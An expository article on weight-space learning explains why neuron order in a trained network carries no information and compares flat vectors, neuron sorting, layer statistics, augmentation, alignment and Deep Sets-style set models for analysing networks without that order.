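# Graph and set encodings of neural networks for analysis that ignores neuron order

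## Why the order of neurons carries no information

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers. The field of weight-space learning uses such lists as data. A second model, called a metanetwork, reads the numbers of the first network, called the input network, and either predicts something about it, such as its accuracy, or returns a changed version of it. Much of the order of the list is arbitrary. If we shuffle the neurons inside the network and move their numbers to match, we get a very different list for a network that behaves exactly as before. Graph and set encodings describe the input network without this arbitrary order. A 2018 thesis on inferring properties of training data compared a graph and a group of sets against a sorted list, and research on the subject has grown quickly since 2023.

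### Neurons, weights and biases

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and the ones in between are called hidden layers. Every neuron after the first layer multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a number of its own called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A flat vector is a single ordered list of all the parameters.

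Here is a network small enough to work through by hand, with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

The first hidden neuron multiplies $x$ by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. The output neuron weights their results by 3 and 5, so the network computes 3 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x). Listing the weights layer by layer gives the flat vector (1, −1, 3, 5). If the two hidden neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the formula becomes 5 relu(−x) + 3 relu(x). This is the same sum in a different order, so the function is the same for every $x$, but all four entries of the flat vector change, giving (−1, 1, 5, 3).

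This holds for networks of any size. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that after the swap, each of the two neurons computes what the other used to compute, and the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before.

### The symmetry in matrices

For a network with one hidden layer, collect the incoming weights of the hidden neurons in a matrix $W_1$ (one row per hidden neuron), their biases in a vector $b_1$, and the output layer's weights and biases in $W_2$ and $b_2$. With $\sigma$ for the activation, the network computes

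$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

A permutation matrix $P$ is a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a vector by $P$ reorders its entries. Reordering the hidden neurons, a neuron permutation, means making three replacements at once: $W_1$ becomes $PW_1$, $b_1$ becomes $Pb_1$, and $W_2$ becomes $W_2P^\top$. Put these into the formula:

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = f(x).$$

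The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so the reordered columns of $W_2$ undo the reordering of the rows of $W_1$. Permuting only $W_1$ would give a different function.

Deeper networks follow the same pattern. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives each layer $l$ its own permutation matrix $P_l$, and replaces $W_l$ with $P_lW_lP_{l-1}^\top$ and $b_l$ with $P_lb_l$. Each hidden weight matrix therefore has its rows permuted by its own layer's permutation and its columns by the previous layer's.

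Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 with the observation that the order of neurons carries no information, and build their metanetwork around it. Other changes to the parameters, such as sign flips and rescalings, can also leave the network's function unchanged. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) analysed sign flips for networks with tanh activations in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, and Zhao (2025) surveys rescalings and other symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

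### Which neurons can change places

Only the hidden neurons can be reordered freely, because the input and output neurons have fixed meanings that come from outside the network. If a network estimates a house's price from its floor area and its age, exchanging the weights of the two inputs makes it treat the age as an area and the area as an age, so its estimates go wrong. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, exchanging the output neurons for "3" and "8" makes it label 3s as 8s and 8s as 3s. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) therefore keeps the input and output order fixed in its definition, which amounts to setting the first and last permutation matrices to the identity. A good encoding must also preserve this order, because otherwise it would mix up networks that compute different things.

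In convolutional networks (CNNs), the usual kind for images, the unit that can be reordered is the channel. A channel is a grid of neurons that share one filter, a small patch of weights that slides across the image. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) describes how a layer's filters can be permuted without changing what the network computes, if the channels inside each filter of the next layer are permuted to match. The positions inside a filter must stay fixed because they correspond to places in the image, and *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou et al., 2024) points out that permuting them changes the network's behaviour.

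### How many orderings there are

A hidden layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings ($n$ factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$). Each layer can take any of its orderings whatever the others do, so the total is the product of the factorials of the hidden widths:

$$n_1! \times n_2! \times \cdots \times n_{L-1}!$$

for a network with $L$ layers of weights. Hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons give 32! × 16! × 8!, or about 2.2 × 10⁵³ flat vectors for one function. Two neurons with identical weights and biases can trade places without changing the list, so the full count needs all the neurons in a layer to differ, a condition that Brea and colleagues state explicitly.

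The random starting weights mostly determine which of these orderings a trained network ends up with. Hecht-Nielsen later showed that such symmetries divide the space of possible weights into wedge-shaped regions that are copies of one another. Reed and Marks report that pure gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error, stays in the region where it began. So a neuron's position in its layer carries no information about the task.

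### Distances between flat vectors

Euclidean distance between flat vectors, the obvious way to compare two networks, can put a network closer to one that computes a different function than to a reordered copy of itself. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. In the small example, (1, −1, 3, 5) and its reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3) differ by 2 in every entry, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The vector (1, −1, 5, 3) differs from the original by 2 in only two entries, so its distance is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. But it encodes 5 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x), which gives 10 at $x = 2$ where the original gives 6.

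Averaging the original and its reordered copy also fails. The result, (0, 0, 4, 4), is a network that outputs zero for every input, even though the original and the copy compute the same non-zero function.

Networks of a more ordinary size can behave alike even when their weights differ greatly. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) trained 1,000 small CNNs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the same settings but different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and pairs of networks scored an average of 88.5% on a measure of agreement over test images. Yet the mean cosine distance between pairs of flat weight vectors was 0.77, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Reordering is surely part of the reason, but separately trained networks also differ in what they compute, and the figures do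 not separate the two causes. They still suggest that raw distance between weight vectors is a poor guide to behaviour.

### Reading a network from its parameters

The case for studying a network's parameters instead of simply running it depends on the task. For predicting accuracy, it is weaker than it may seem. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) concede that testing a network on held-out data would probably be a very strong baseline. They mainly wanted to learn what the weights reveal about training, with some saved computation as a minor benefit. Other tasks leave less choice. In property inference, the analyst does not have the training data and tries to deduce a statistical property of it from the model, such as the share of women among the faces in a photo collection. With an implicit neural representation (INR), the parameters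 are the data. An INR is a small network trained to reproduce one signal. For example, it might take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so that its weights represent one picture and classifying the picture means classifying the weights.

A metanetwork learns such tasks from examples, each of which is a whole trained network. The collection of networks is called a model zoo. To build one, Unterthiner and colleagues fixed a small CNN architecture with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and 4,970 parameters in total. For each of four image datasets, they drew about 30,000 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and the activation function, and trained one network with each combination. They recorded every network's accuracy on test images, which never exceeded 56% for greyscale images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. This gave them nearly 120,000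 pairs of a parameter list and an accuracy. They set aside about half of the networks of each dataset for the final evaluation, and trained predictors to minimise the squared error between predicted and recorded accuracy. The architecture's channels can be ordered in 16! × 16! × 16! ways, or about 9 × 10³⁹, so a zoo of 120,000 networks can include only a tiny fraction of the orderings.

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same accuracy, so if one is in the training set and the other in the evaluation set, a metanetwork can score well by recognising the training settings. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by using a single seed per combination of training settings. Schürholt and colleagues, whose 27 zoos hold 50,360 networks, saved most of them after every pass through the training data and kept all saved states of a run in the same set. They also built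 some zoos with only ten seeds, repeated across all settings. Networks in such a zoo that share a seed and an initialisation method start from identical weights, and so in the same neuron order. This probably makes the task easier for a metanetwork that reads flat vectors than it would be with networks from unrelated sources.

Every example in a zoo requires a full training run, so most zoos consist of small networks. INRs take little compute to train, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a zoo of more than 1.4 million of them, made from the ImageNet image collection. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, assembled zoos with much larger input networks, of up to 86 million parameters. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) instead describes a model trained on networks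 downloaded from Hugging Face, a public repository. This model often did better than models trained on laboratory zoos, even though the downloaded networks have no common starting point and nobody has put their neurons in a matching order.

### Invariance and equivariance

What should a metanetwork do when it receives a reordered copy of a network it has already seen? That depends on the kind of answer it gives. Write $v$ for the parameters of the input network, $g \cdot v$ for the same parameters after a neuron permutation $g$, and $\Psi$ for the metanetwork. It is permutation invariant if

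$$\Psi(g \cdot v) = \Psi(v)$$

for every $g$ and $v$, so that all reordered copies get the same answer. It is permutation equivariant if

$$\Psi(g \cdot v) = g \cdot \Psi(v),$$

so that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

Tasks with one answer per network require invariance. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, include accuracy prediction and INR classification among these tasks. Property inference also requires invariance, since reordering a network's neurons cannot change what data it was trained on. For tasks with one answer per weight, which require equivariance, the paper's examples include editing the image or scene that an INR stores and predicting a pruning mask, which marks the weights to keep when shrinking a network.

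Pruning shows why an invariant answer would be wrong for the second kind of task. Suppose the rule is to delete the hidden neuron with the smaller outgoing weight. For (1, −1, 3, 5) that is the first neuron, so the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1), with 1 for "keep", and the remaining network computes 5 relu(−x). In the reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3) the same neuron is second, so the mask must be (1, 0, 1, 0). An invariant metanetwork would return the first mask again, which would delete the other neuron and leave 3 relu(x).

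Invariance to neuron order is easy to get but not enough, because an invariant summary can give the same value for networks that compute different functions. Suppose a network has weights (1, −1, 3, 5), where the first two are the hidden neurons' incoming weights and the last two are their outgoing weights. The sum of all the weights is 8 for this network and for its reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3), but it is also 8 for (1, −1, 5, 3), which computes a different function. A better summary multiplies each hidden neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adds the products. This gives −2 for the original and its reordered copy, and +2 for the different function. It distinguishes them because it keeps track of which weights belong to the same neuron, and an encoding must preserve that information when it discards the order.

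## Flat parameter vectors and the ways to repair them

A flat vector keeps every weight, so anyone who knows the architecture can work out which weights belong to the same neuron. But it also keeps the arbitrary order of the neurons. An ordinary classifier that takes flat vectors as input still works well enough for some tasks. For others, researchers have sorted the neurons, replaced the weights with statistics, trained on copies of the networks with their neurons reordered, or aligned every network to a reference.

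### A network as one row of data

*Property Inference Attacks with Fully Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) describes the usual procedure for property inference. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether women made up more than half of a network's training data. The analyst trains many networks, called shadow models, with the same architecture as the target. Half are trained on data with more than 50% women and half on data with less. Each shadow model's weights and biases form one row of a table, labeled by the kind of data it was trained on. The analyst trains a classifier on this table and then applies it to the target network's parameters.

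Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy in the same way with three standard tools: a linear model, boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs add up) and a fully connected neural network. All three tie what they learn to positions in the list. The linear model has one coefficient for each of the 4,970 positions, and a tree might branch on whether the 17th number exceeds a threshold. But if the input networks started from different random weights, the 17th number belongs to unrelated neurons in different networks.

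The small network from the previous section, with flat vector (1, −1, 3, 5), shows what this means for a linear model. With coefficients $c_1$ to $c_4$, the model's score for the network is

$$c_1 - c_2 + 3c_3 + 5c_4,$$

and its score for the reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3) is

$$-c_1 + c_2 + 5c_3 + 3c_4.$$

For the score to ignore neuron order in every network of this shape, $c_1$ must equal $c_2$ and $c_3$ must equal $c_4$. The model can then use only the sum of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights, which are 0 and 8 here. The network with vector (1, −1, 5, 3) has the same two sums but computes a different function. So a linear model's score either depends on neuron order or ignores which weights belong to the same neuron.

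Trees and neural networks can represent richer functions that ignore order, but their design doesn't steer them towards one. They have to learn separately for each place a pattern can occur that it means the same thing. In a network with 16 channels per layer, a pattern that involves one channel in each of two neighbouring hidden layers can occur in 16 × 16 = 256 places. *Lessons Learned* (2022), which studies defences against property inference, attributes a classifier's difficulty with shadow models to this problem, because each shadow model is trained individually and its neurons most likely end up in a different order.

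Routine preprocessing often standardises each position in the parameter vector by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* points out that these averages are essentially arbitrary when neurons can change places. The paper instead uses a single mean and standard deviation for all the weights in a layer, and another pair for its biases.

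Arbitrary neuron order hurts predictions from flat vectors more in some collections of networks, called zoos, than in others. The thesis *Hyper-Representations* (2024) fitted linear models to flat vectors from several zoos of small MNIST networks and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. R² for predicting accuracy was −0.11 in a zoo with varied training settings and randomly drawn seeds. It was 0.92 in a zoo of 1,000 networks with identical settings and different seeds, although those networks had no common neuron order either.

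This is probably because the second zoo poses an easier problem. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in a paper also titled *Hyper-Representations*, found that networks that differ only in their seed develop very similarly during training. Accuracy then mostly reflects how far training has progressed, which a linear model can probably estimate from simple totals of the weights.

### Sorting the neurons

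Sorting the neurons in each hidden layer into a standard order gives reordered copies of a network the same flat vector. The analyst computes a number, called a key, from each neuron's weights, then arranges the neurons by increasing key and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them. In the small example, using the incoming weight as the key turns both (1, −1, 3, 5) and its reordered copy into (−1, 1, 5, 3).

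*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) represented a network as a sorted and normalised vector, as a graph, and as a group of sets. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), this kind of attack sorted neurons by the magnitude of the sum of their weights. That sum does not depend on the order of the neurons in the neighbouring layers, so each layer can be sorted on its own.

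Other keys need more care. Sorensen (2020), in *Understanding and Collapsing Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a bachelor's thesis, treats a neuron's outgoing weights $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ like the digits of a number in base $p$:

$$\text{key} = w_1 + p\,w_2 + p^2 w_3 + \cdots$$

This key depends on the order of the next layer. The algorithm therefore starts with the last hidden layer, whose outgoing weights lead to output neurons in a fixed order, and works backwards. Sorensen keeps $p$ slightly above 1 because high powers of a larger base soon become too large for a computer to store.

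Sorting removes the effect of reordering completely, unless two different neurons have exactly the same key. The trouble comes from keys that are nearly equal. Take a network with two hidden neurons, again sorted by incoming weight. Neuron A has incoming weight 0.500 and outgoing weight 3, and neuron B has 0.501 and −4. The sorted vector is

$$(0.500,\ 0.501,\ 3,\ -4).$$

Now suppose a little more training raises A's incoming weight to 0.502. At $x = 1$ the network's output changes by only 0.006. But A now comes after B, so the sorted vector becomes

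$$(0.501,\ 0.502,\ -4,\ 3).$$

Sorting increases the distance between the old and new networks from 0.002 to about 9.9, so a classifier that reads sorted vectors receives very different inputs for two networks that behave almost identically.

Near-ties are common in wide layers. If the keys of 512 neurons are spread over an interval of length 1, neighbouring keys are about 0.002 apart on average. The online notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* suggest the useful requirement that nearby networks should have nearby standard forms. Sorting by a single number does not meet this requirement.

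Sorting also does not ensure that neurons in the same position have similar functions. Sorensen trained 1,000 networks on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and measured the distances between their weight matrices. Sorting reduced the mean distance between first-layer matrices from 82.90 to 82.66, or 0.3%. The mean for the second layer, whose weights supplied the sorting key, fell from 16.29 to 15.16, or 7%. Sorensen did not search for the best pairing of neurons, so the experiment does not show how much closer a better method could have brought these networks.

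### Statistics for each layer

Unterthiner and colleagues also tried replacing the weights with summary statistics, a method that later papers call StatNN. For each layer, they computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases. With four layers, this gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers in place of 4,970 parameters. Reordering the neurons moves parameters around within a layer without changing their values, so all 56 numbers stay the same.

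The statistics have no near-tie problem, since a tiny change in a weight changes them only slightly. But they don't record which weights belong to the same neuron. The vectors (1, −1, 3, 5) and (1, −1, 5, 3) both have the values 1 and −1 in the first layer and 3 and 5 in the second, so all their statistics are the same, although the two networks compute different functions.

In a larger network, the statistics are the same for far more arrangements of the weights than they need to be. The second convolutional layer in Unterthiner and colleagues' architecture has 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 filter weights. Reordering the channels on both sides of the layer can produce at most 16! × 16!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, arrangements of these weights. The statistics are the same for all 2,304! arrangements, a number with more than 6,700 digits, and nearly all of these would make the network compute a different function.

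This loss mattered little for predicting accuracy. On networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the 56 statistics did slightly better than the full flat vector. Boosted trees also did about as well with the 170 parameters of the final layer as with all 4,970. In that zoo, a predictor could therefore get much of the information about accuracy from the general size and spread of the weights, without knowing how the neurons were connected.

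Layer statistics are still used. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) predicted how accurate partly trained networks would become, in order to stop the weak ones early. Weight statistics worked best for forecasts five epochs (passes through the training data) ahead, but a learned representation of the weights worked better for final accuracy.

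### Training on reordered copies

Another option, called data augmentation, is to keep the flat vector and train the metanetwork on many orderings of each input network's neurons. Reordering a network takes almost no computation, while training a new one takes a lot. In image recognition, researchers similarly train on mirrored photographs so that a model learns to recognize a cat facing either way.

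Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth used it for a metanetwork that compresses a flat vector into a short code. The metanetwork is trained to reconstruct the original weights from the code. It is also trained to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same network and different codes to different networks. The alterations include permuting neurons and setting a random stretch of the vector to zero.

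Schürholt and colleagues tested the effect of permutations and random erasing on a zoo of 1,000 tiny networks, each with 100 parameters, which classify 4 × 4 images of four Tetris shapes. Without alterations, the combined objective gave an R² of 0.49 for reconstructing the weights of unseen networks. Permutations raised it to 0.73, and adding random erasing raised it to 0.84. Without permutations, performance on unseen networks got worse after a few epochs, and they concluded that the metanetwork was overfitting.

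The test used 120 permutations. A two-layer network with 16 inputs, 4 outputs and 100 weights has five hidden neurons if it has no biases, and five neurons can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways. The test may therefore have covered every ordering.

Training on every ordering is impossible for larger networks. Even if a metanetwork received a new ordering of every network in each of 2,500 epochs, the longest training that Schürholt and colleagues report, it would receive fewer than one in 10³⁶ of the possible orderings for Unterthiner and colleagues' architecture. It does not need them all, just as an image classifier does not need every possible photograph of a cat. But it learns only a tendency to give similar answers to reordered copies, with no guarantee for orderings that were not in its training data. Adding a penalty for unequal answers strengthens the tendency but still gives no guarantee.

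### Aligning networks to a reference

Sorting looks at one network at a time. Alignment instead picks a reference network and reorders every other network to match it as closely as possible. Write $A_l$ for the weight matrices of the reference and $W_l$ for those of the network to be aligned. Leaving out the biases, the task is to find the permutations that minimise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert A_l - P_l W_l P_{l-1}^\top \rVert^2,$$

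where $P_0$ and $P_L$ are again the identity.

Permuting a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the products of matching weights. For a network with one hidden layer, this means scoring each pair of neurons and choosing the pairing with the highest total.

Suppose the reference is (1, −1, 3, 5) and the other network is its reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3). Written as incoming and outgoing weights, the neurons of the reference are (1, 3) and (−1, 5), and those of the copy are (−1, 5) and (1, 3). Multiplying matching weights and adding them up gives the scores:

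| | Copy's first neuron (−1, 5) | Copy's second neuron (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's first neuron (1, 3) | 14 | 10 |
| Reference's second neuron (−1, 5) | 26 | 14 |

Keeping the copy's order gives 14 + 14 = 28, and swapping its neurons gives 10 + 26 = 36. The swap has the higher total and makes the two vectors identical. Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly without trying every pairing, even for layers with hundreds of neurons.

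Deeper networks are harder because the matrix between two hidden layers is multiplied by both $P_l$ and $P_{l-1}$, so the best order for one layer depends on the order chosen for the other. In practice, one can hold all layers but one fixed, solve the assignment problem for that layer, move on to the next, and repeat until nothing improves. This search can stop when no change to a single layer would help, even though changing two layers together would. Two reordered copies of the same deep network can then end up in different arrangements because their searches started from different places.

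Han and colleagues name Git Re-Basin as a practical alignment algorithm, developed to merge independently trained networks. They also describe creating extra training examples for a metanetwork by blending the weights of two networks, usually after aligning them.

Alignment has further drawbacks for reading flat vectors. Each new network must be matched to the reference before the metanetwork can process it. The result depends on the choice of reference, and a neuron with no real counterpart in the reference is still paired with one of its neurons. When two pairings have nearly the same total score, a tiny change in the weights can change which one is chosen, causing the same kind of jump as a near-tie in sorting. A metanetwork that is equivariant by design does not need alignment.

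### Networks with a common starting point

A flat vector needs no repair if all the input networks were fine-tuned from one trained network. Fine-tuning continues a network's training on new data and usually changes its weights only a little. The 17th neuron of every fine-tuned version is then a slightly altered form of the same original neuron, so its position carries information. Relatedly, *Model Merging* (2026) notes that moving in a straight line from one network's weights to another's works most easily when the two share their initial weights and the first part of their training.

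Neuron order largely survives further training in large language models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared blocks of layers in these models before and after such training. The cosine similarity between the two versions of each block stayed above 0.99.

Each block contains parallel units called attention heads, which can swap places, as neurons can, if their weights move with them. When the researchers randomly shuffled the heads in the further-trained versions, the similarity of the attention weights fell from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15 in all three models tested. So the near-perfect match depended on the heads being in the same order in both versions.

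The thesis *Hyper-Representations* tests flat vectors more directly, although its networks were trained from random weights and not fine-tuned. In the MNIST zoo with random seeds, predicting accuracy from the flat vector gave an R² of −0.11. In the counterpart zoo with ten repeated seeds, where many networks share their starting weights, the R² was 0.67. Layer statistics reached 0.70 there and did almost equally well in the zoo with random seeds.

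Part of this gain may come from recognising the starting weights. A linear model identified a network's initialisation method in 94% of cases with fixed seeds and 43% with random seeds. Schürholt and colleagues had warned in 2021 that sharing one seed across a zoo might create such shortcuts. A predictor that relies on them would probably fail on networks with different starting weights.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *The Reference Matters* that, for fine-tuned networks, it helps to subtract the weights they all started from. Their metanetwork uses one layer's weight matrix rather than a whole flat vector. It multiplies that matrix, and products of the matrix with its own transpose, by learned vectors called probes, and uses the results to predict which image classes the network's training data contained.

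Using the change from the original weights instead of the weights themselves raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. For models pretrained with the DINO method, accuracy barely changed (77.88% and 77.89%). Layer statistics gave only 50.5% to 65.8% across the four kinds of model tested, so discarding the order can reduce accuracy considerably when the order is meaningful.

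Subtracting a fixed matrix neither adds nor removes information, so the improvement must come from making the differences between networks easier to learn from. The original weights are not necessary, since Shin and colleagues got their best results by starting from the average of the fine-tuned networks and adjusting this reference during training. If nobody knows which networks share an origin, they suggest grouping the networks by the distances between their weights.

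All of this relies on the neurons keeping their original order. If someone shuffles the neurons of a fine-tuned network before publishing it, the network behaves the same, but subtracting the original weights would compare unrelated neurons, and the distances would no longer reveal where the network came from.

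## How a set model ignores order

Sorting, augmentation and alignment are meant to undo the effect of order in an ordered list. A set model is designed so that order cannot affect its output. Its input is a collection of elements, each a number or a vector. For a neural network, the elements hold the weights, but the mathematics is the same for any collection, so the examples here use plain numbers. The collection is a multiset, which means that an element can occur more than once, as in {3, 5, 5}.

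### Adding up the elements

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed the design that most later set models build on:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

The function $\phi$ turns each element into a vector, the sum adds these vectors entry by entry, and $\rho$ turns the total into the answer. In practice $\phi$ and $\rho$ are small neural networks trained together.

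Suppose the task is to find the larger of two numbers. Let $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$. For {3, 5} the vectors are (3, 9) and (5, 25), and they add up to (8, 34). Write $s$ for the sum and $q$ for the sum of squares. The function

$$\rho(s, q) = \frac{s + \sqrt{2q - s^2}}{2}$$

then gives (8 + √4)/2 = 5, because $2q - s^2$ is the square of the difference between the two numbers.

Any function of this form is permutation invariant because every element goes through the same $\phi$, the sum is the same in any order, and $\rho$ receives only the sum. This invariance holds even with random weights, so training on reordered copies is unnecessary.

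Sharing one $\phi$ also lets the model apply what it learns from one element to all of them and accept sets of any size. Zaheer and colleagues tested this by training models to add up at most 10 digits and then giving them up to 100. Their model kept its accuracy much better than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. They also tested it on images of handwritten digits. A model that misreads 1% of single digits would misread at least one in about 40% of sets of 50, and their model's error rate on sets of that size was close to this.

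### Why sums are enough

Conversely, under certain conditions, every permutation-invariant function can be written in this form. Zaheer and colleagues proved this for two cases.

In one case the elements come from a countable universe, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $\phi$ can map element $c$ to $4^{-c}$. The set containing elements 1 and 3 then has the total 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the digits show exactly which elements are present. This code fails when elements repeat, because four copies of element 2 add up to 4/16 = 1/4, the same as one copy of element 1. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) handles repeats by giving each element its own prime $p$ and using $\phi = -\log p$. The total then determines the product of the primes, which has only one prime factorisation.

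Wagstaff and colleagues explain why the countable case does not cover everything in practice, even though a computer can store only finitely many different numbers. The code gives unrelated values to numbers that are almost equal, so $\phi$ jumps everywhere. Neural networks with the usual activations, however, compute continuous functions, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

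The more useful case has a fixed number $M$ of real numbers as elements and a continuous function $f$. Here both $\phi$ and $\rho$ can be continuous too. The proof takes $\phi(x) = (x, x^2, \dots, x^M)$, so that the totals are the sum of the elements, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the $M$th powers. It then shows that these totals determine the set:

1. Formulas known as the Newton–Girard identities convert the sums of powers into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the elements. For {3, 5}, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 34, so the product of the elements is (8² − 34)/2 = 15 and the polynomial is $x^2 - 8x + 15$.
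2. Solving the polynomial recovers the elements. Here it factors into $(x-3)(x-5)$, so the set must be {3, 5}. The order is lost, but nothing else is.
3. The function $\rho$ recovers the elements from the totals and applies $f$ to them. It is continuous because the roots of a polynomial change continuously with its coefficients.

The same $\phi$ works for every $f$, so only $\rho$ depends on the task. The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\rho$ exists, but not that it is simple or that training will find it. The construction is also impractical. With 512 elements between 0 and 1, it would raise an element of 0.9 to the power 512, giving about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A trained $\phi$ can use functions that are numerically better behaved.

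Summing powers of each coordinate separately cannot distinguish some sets of vectors. The sets {(1, 3), (2, 5)} and {(1, 5), (2, 3)} have the same first coordinates and the same second coordinates, so all such sums agree. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* that this loses the alignment between coordinates. Layer statistics have the same weakness. If $\phi$ also multiplies the coordinates within each element, the products add up to 13 for the first set and 11 for the second. Wang and colleagues instead take powers of several weighted combinations of the coordinates, and prove that this can represent any continuous invariant function of a set of vectors exactly.

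### How wide the sum must be

Two totals, the sum and the sum of squares, are enough to identify two numbers but not three. For example, the sets {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} both have the sum 12 and the sum of squares 62, but their sums of cubes are 342 and 378. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that, whatever the choice of $\phi$, the summed vector needs at least $M$ entries to represent every continuous invariant function of up to $M$ real numbers, and that $M$ entries are enough. This refuted a conjecture by Zaheer and colleagues that the form would work for sets of every size at once.

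Their proof uses the maximum. Suppose a model of this form computes the maximum correctly for all sets of up to $M$ numbers, and two sets of the same size have the same total. Their maxima must then be equal, because $\rho$ receives the same input. Removing the largest element from each set subtracts the same vector from both totals, so the remaining elements also have equal totals, and therefore equal maxima. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical. The total must therefore determine every element, even though the model only has to output the largest. This requires the total to have at least $M$ components, because no continuous function can map $M$ freely varying numbers to fewer than $M$ numbers without sending two different inputs to the same output.

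A single total of $\phi(x)$ over a two-element set does not determine the set's maximum. If $\phi(x) = x$, then {3, 5} and {2, 6} both total 8 but have different maxima. Any other continuous $\phi$ has the same problem, because raising one element a little and lowering the other by the right amount leaves the total unchanged.

Exact answers are a strict standard, though, and the maximum is easy to approximate. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, do it with a single total:

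$$\max(X) \approx \frac{1}{a}\log \sum_{x \in X} e^{ax},$$

with an error of at most $(\log M)/a$. For 512 elements, an error below 0.01 requires $a$ to be about 624. An element equal to 1 then contributes roughly 10²⁷¹ to the sum, far more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold, so even this shortcut has a practical cost.

Other functions cannot be approximated well when the model's sum is too narrow. One example, which is trivial to compute after sorting, orders $M$ numbers between −1 and 1 from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them. If $M$ is even, the result lies between 0 and 2, so a constant guess of 1 is off by at most 1. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that a continuous model whose sum is even one entry too narrow has a worst-case error at least as large as that of this constant guess.

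For sets of vectors, the sum needs more entries as the vectors get longer. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, proved that approximating every continuous invariant function of $n$ vectors with $d$ numbers each requires a sum with at least $d(n-1)$ entries. They credit Dym and Gortler with showing that $2nd + 1$ entries are enough.

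For a layer of 512 neurons, each described by 10 numbers, the sum needs at least 5,110 entries, and 10,241 are enough. An older construction, which had a separate entry for every product of coordinates up to a certain degree, would have needed about 4 × 10²⁰. The lower bound of 5,110 is almost as large as the 5,120 numbers that describe the layer, so a model that pools such a layer into a vector of a few hundred entries cannot compute every invariant function of it.

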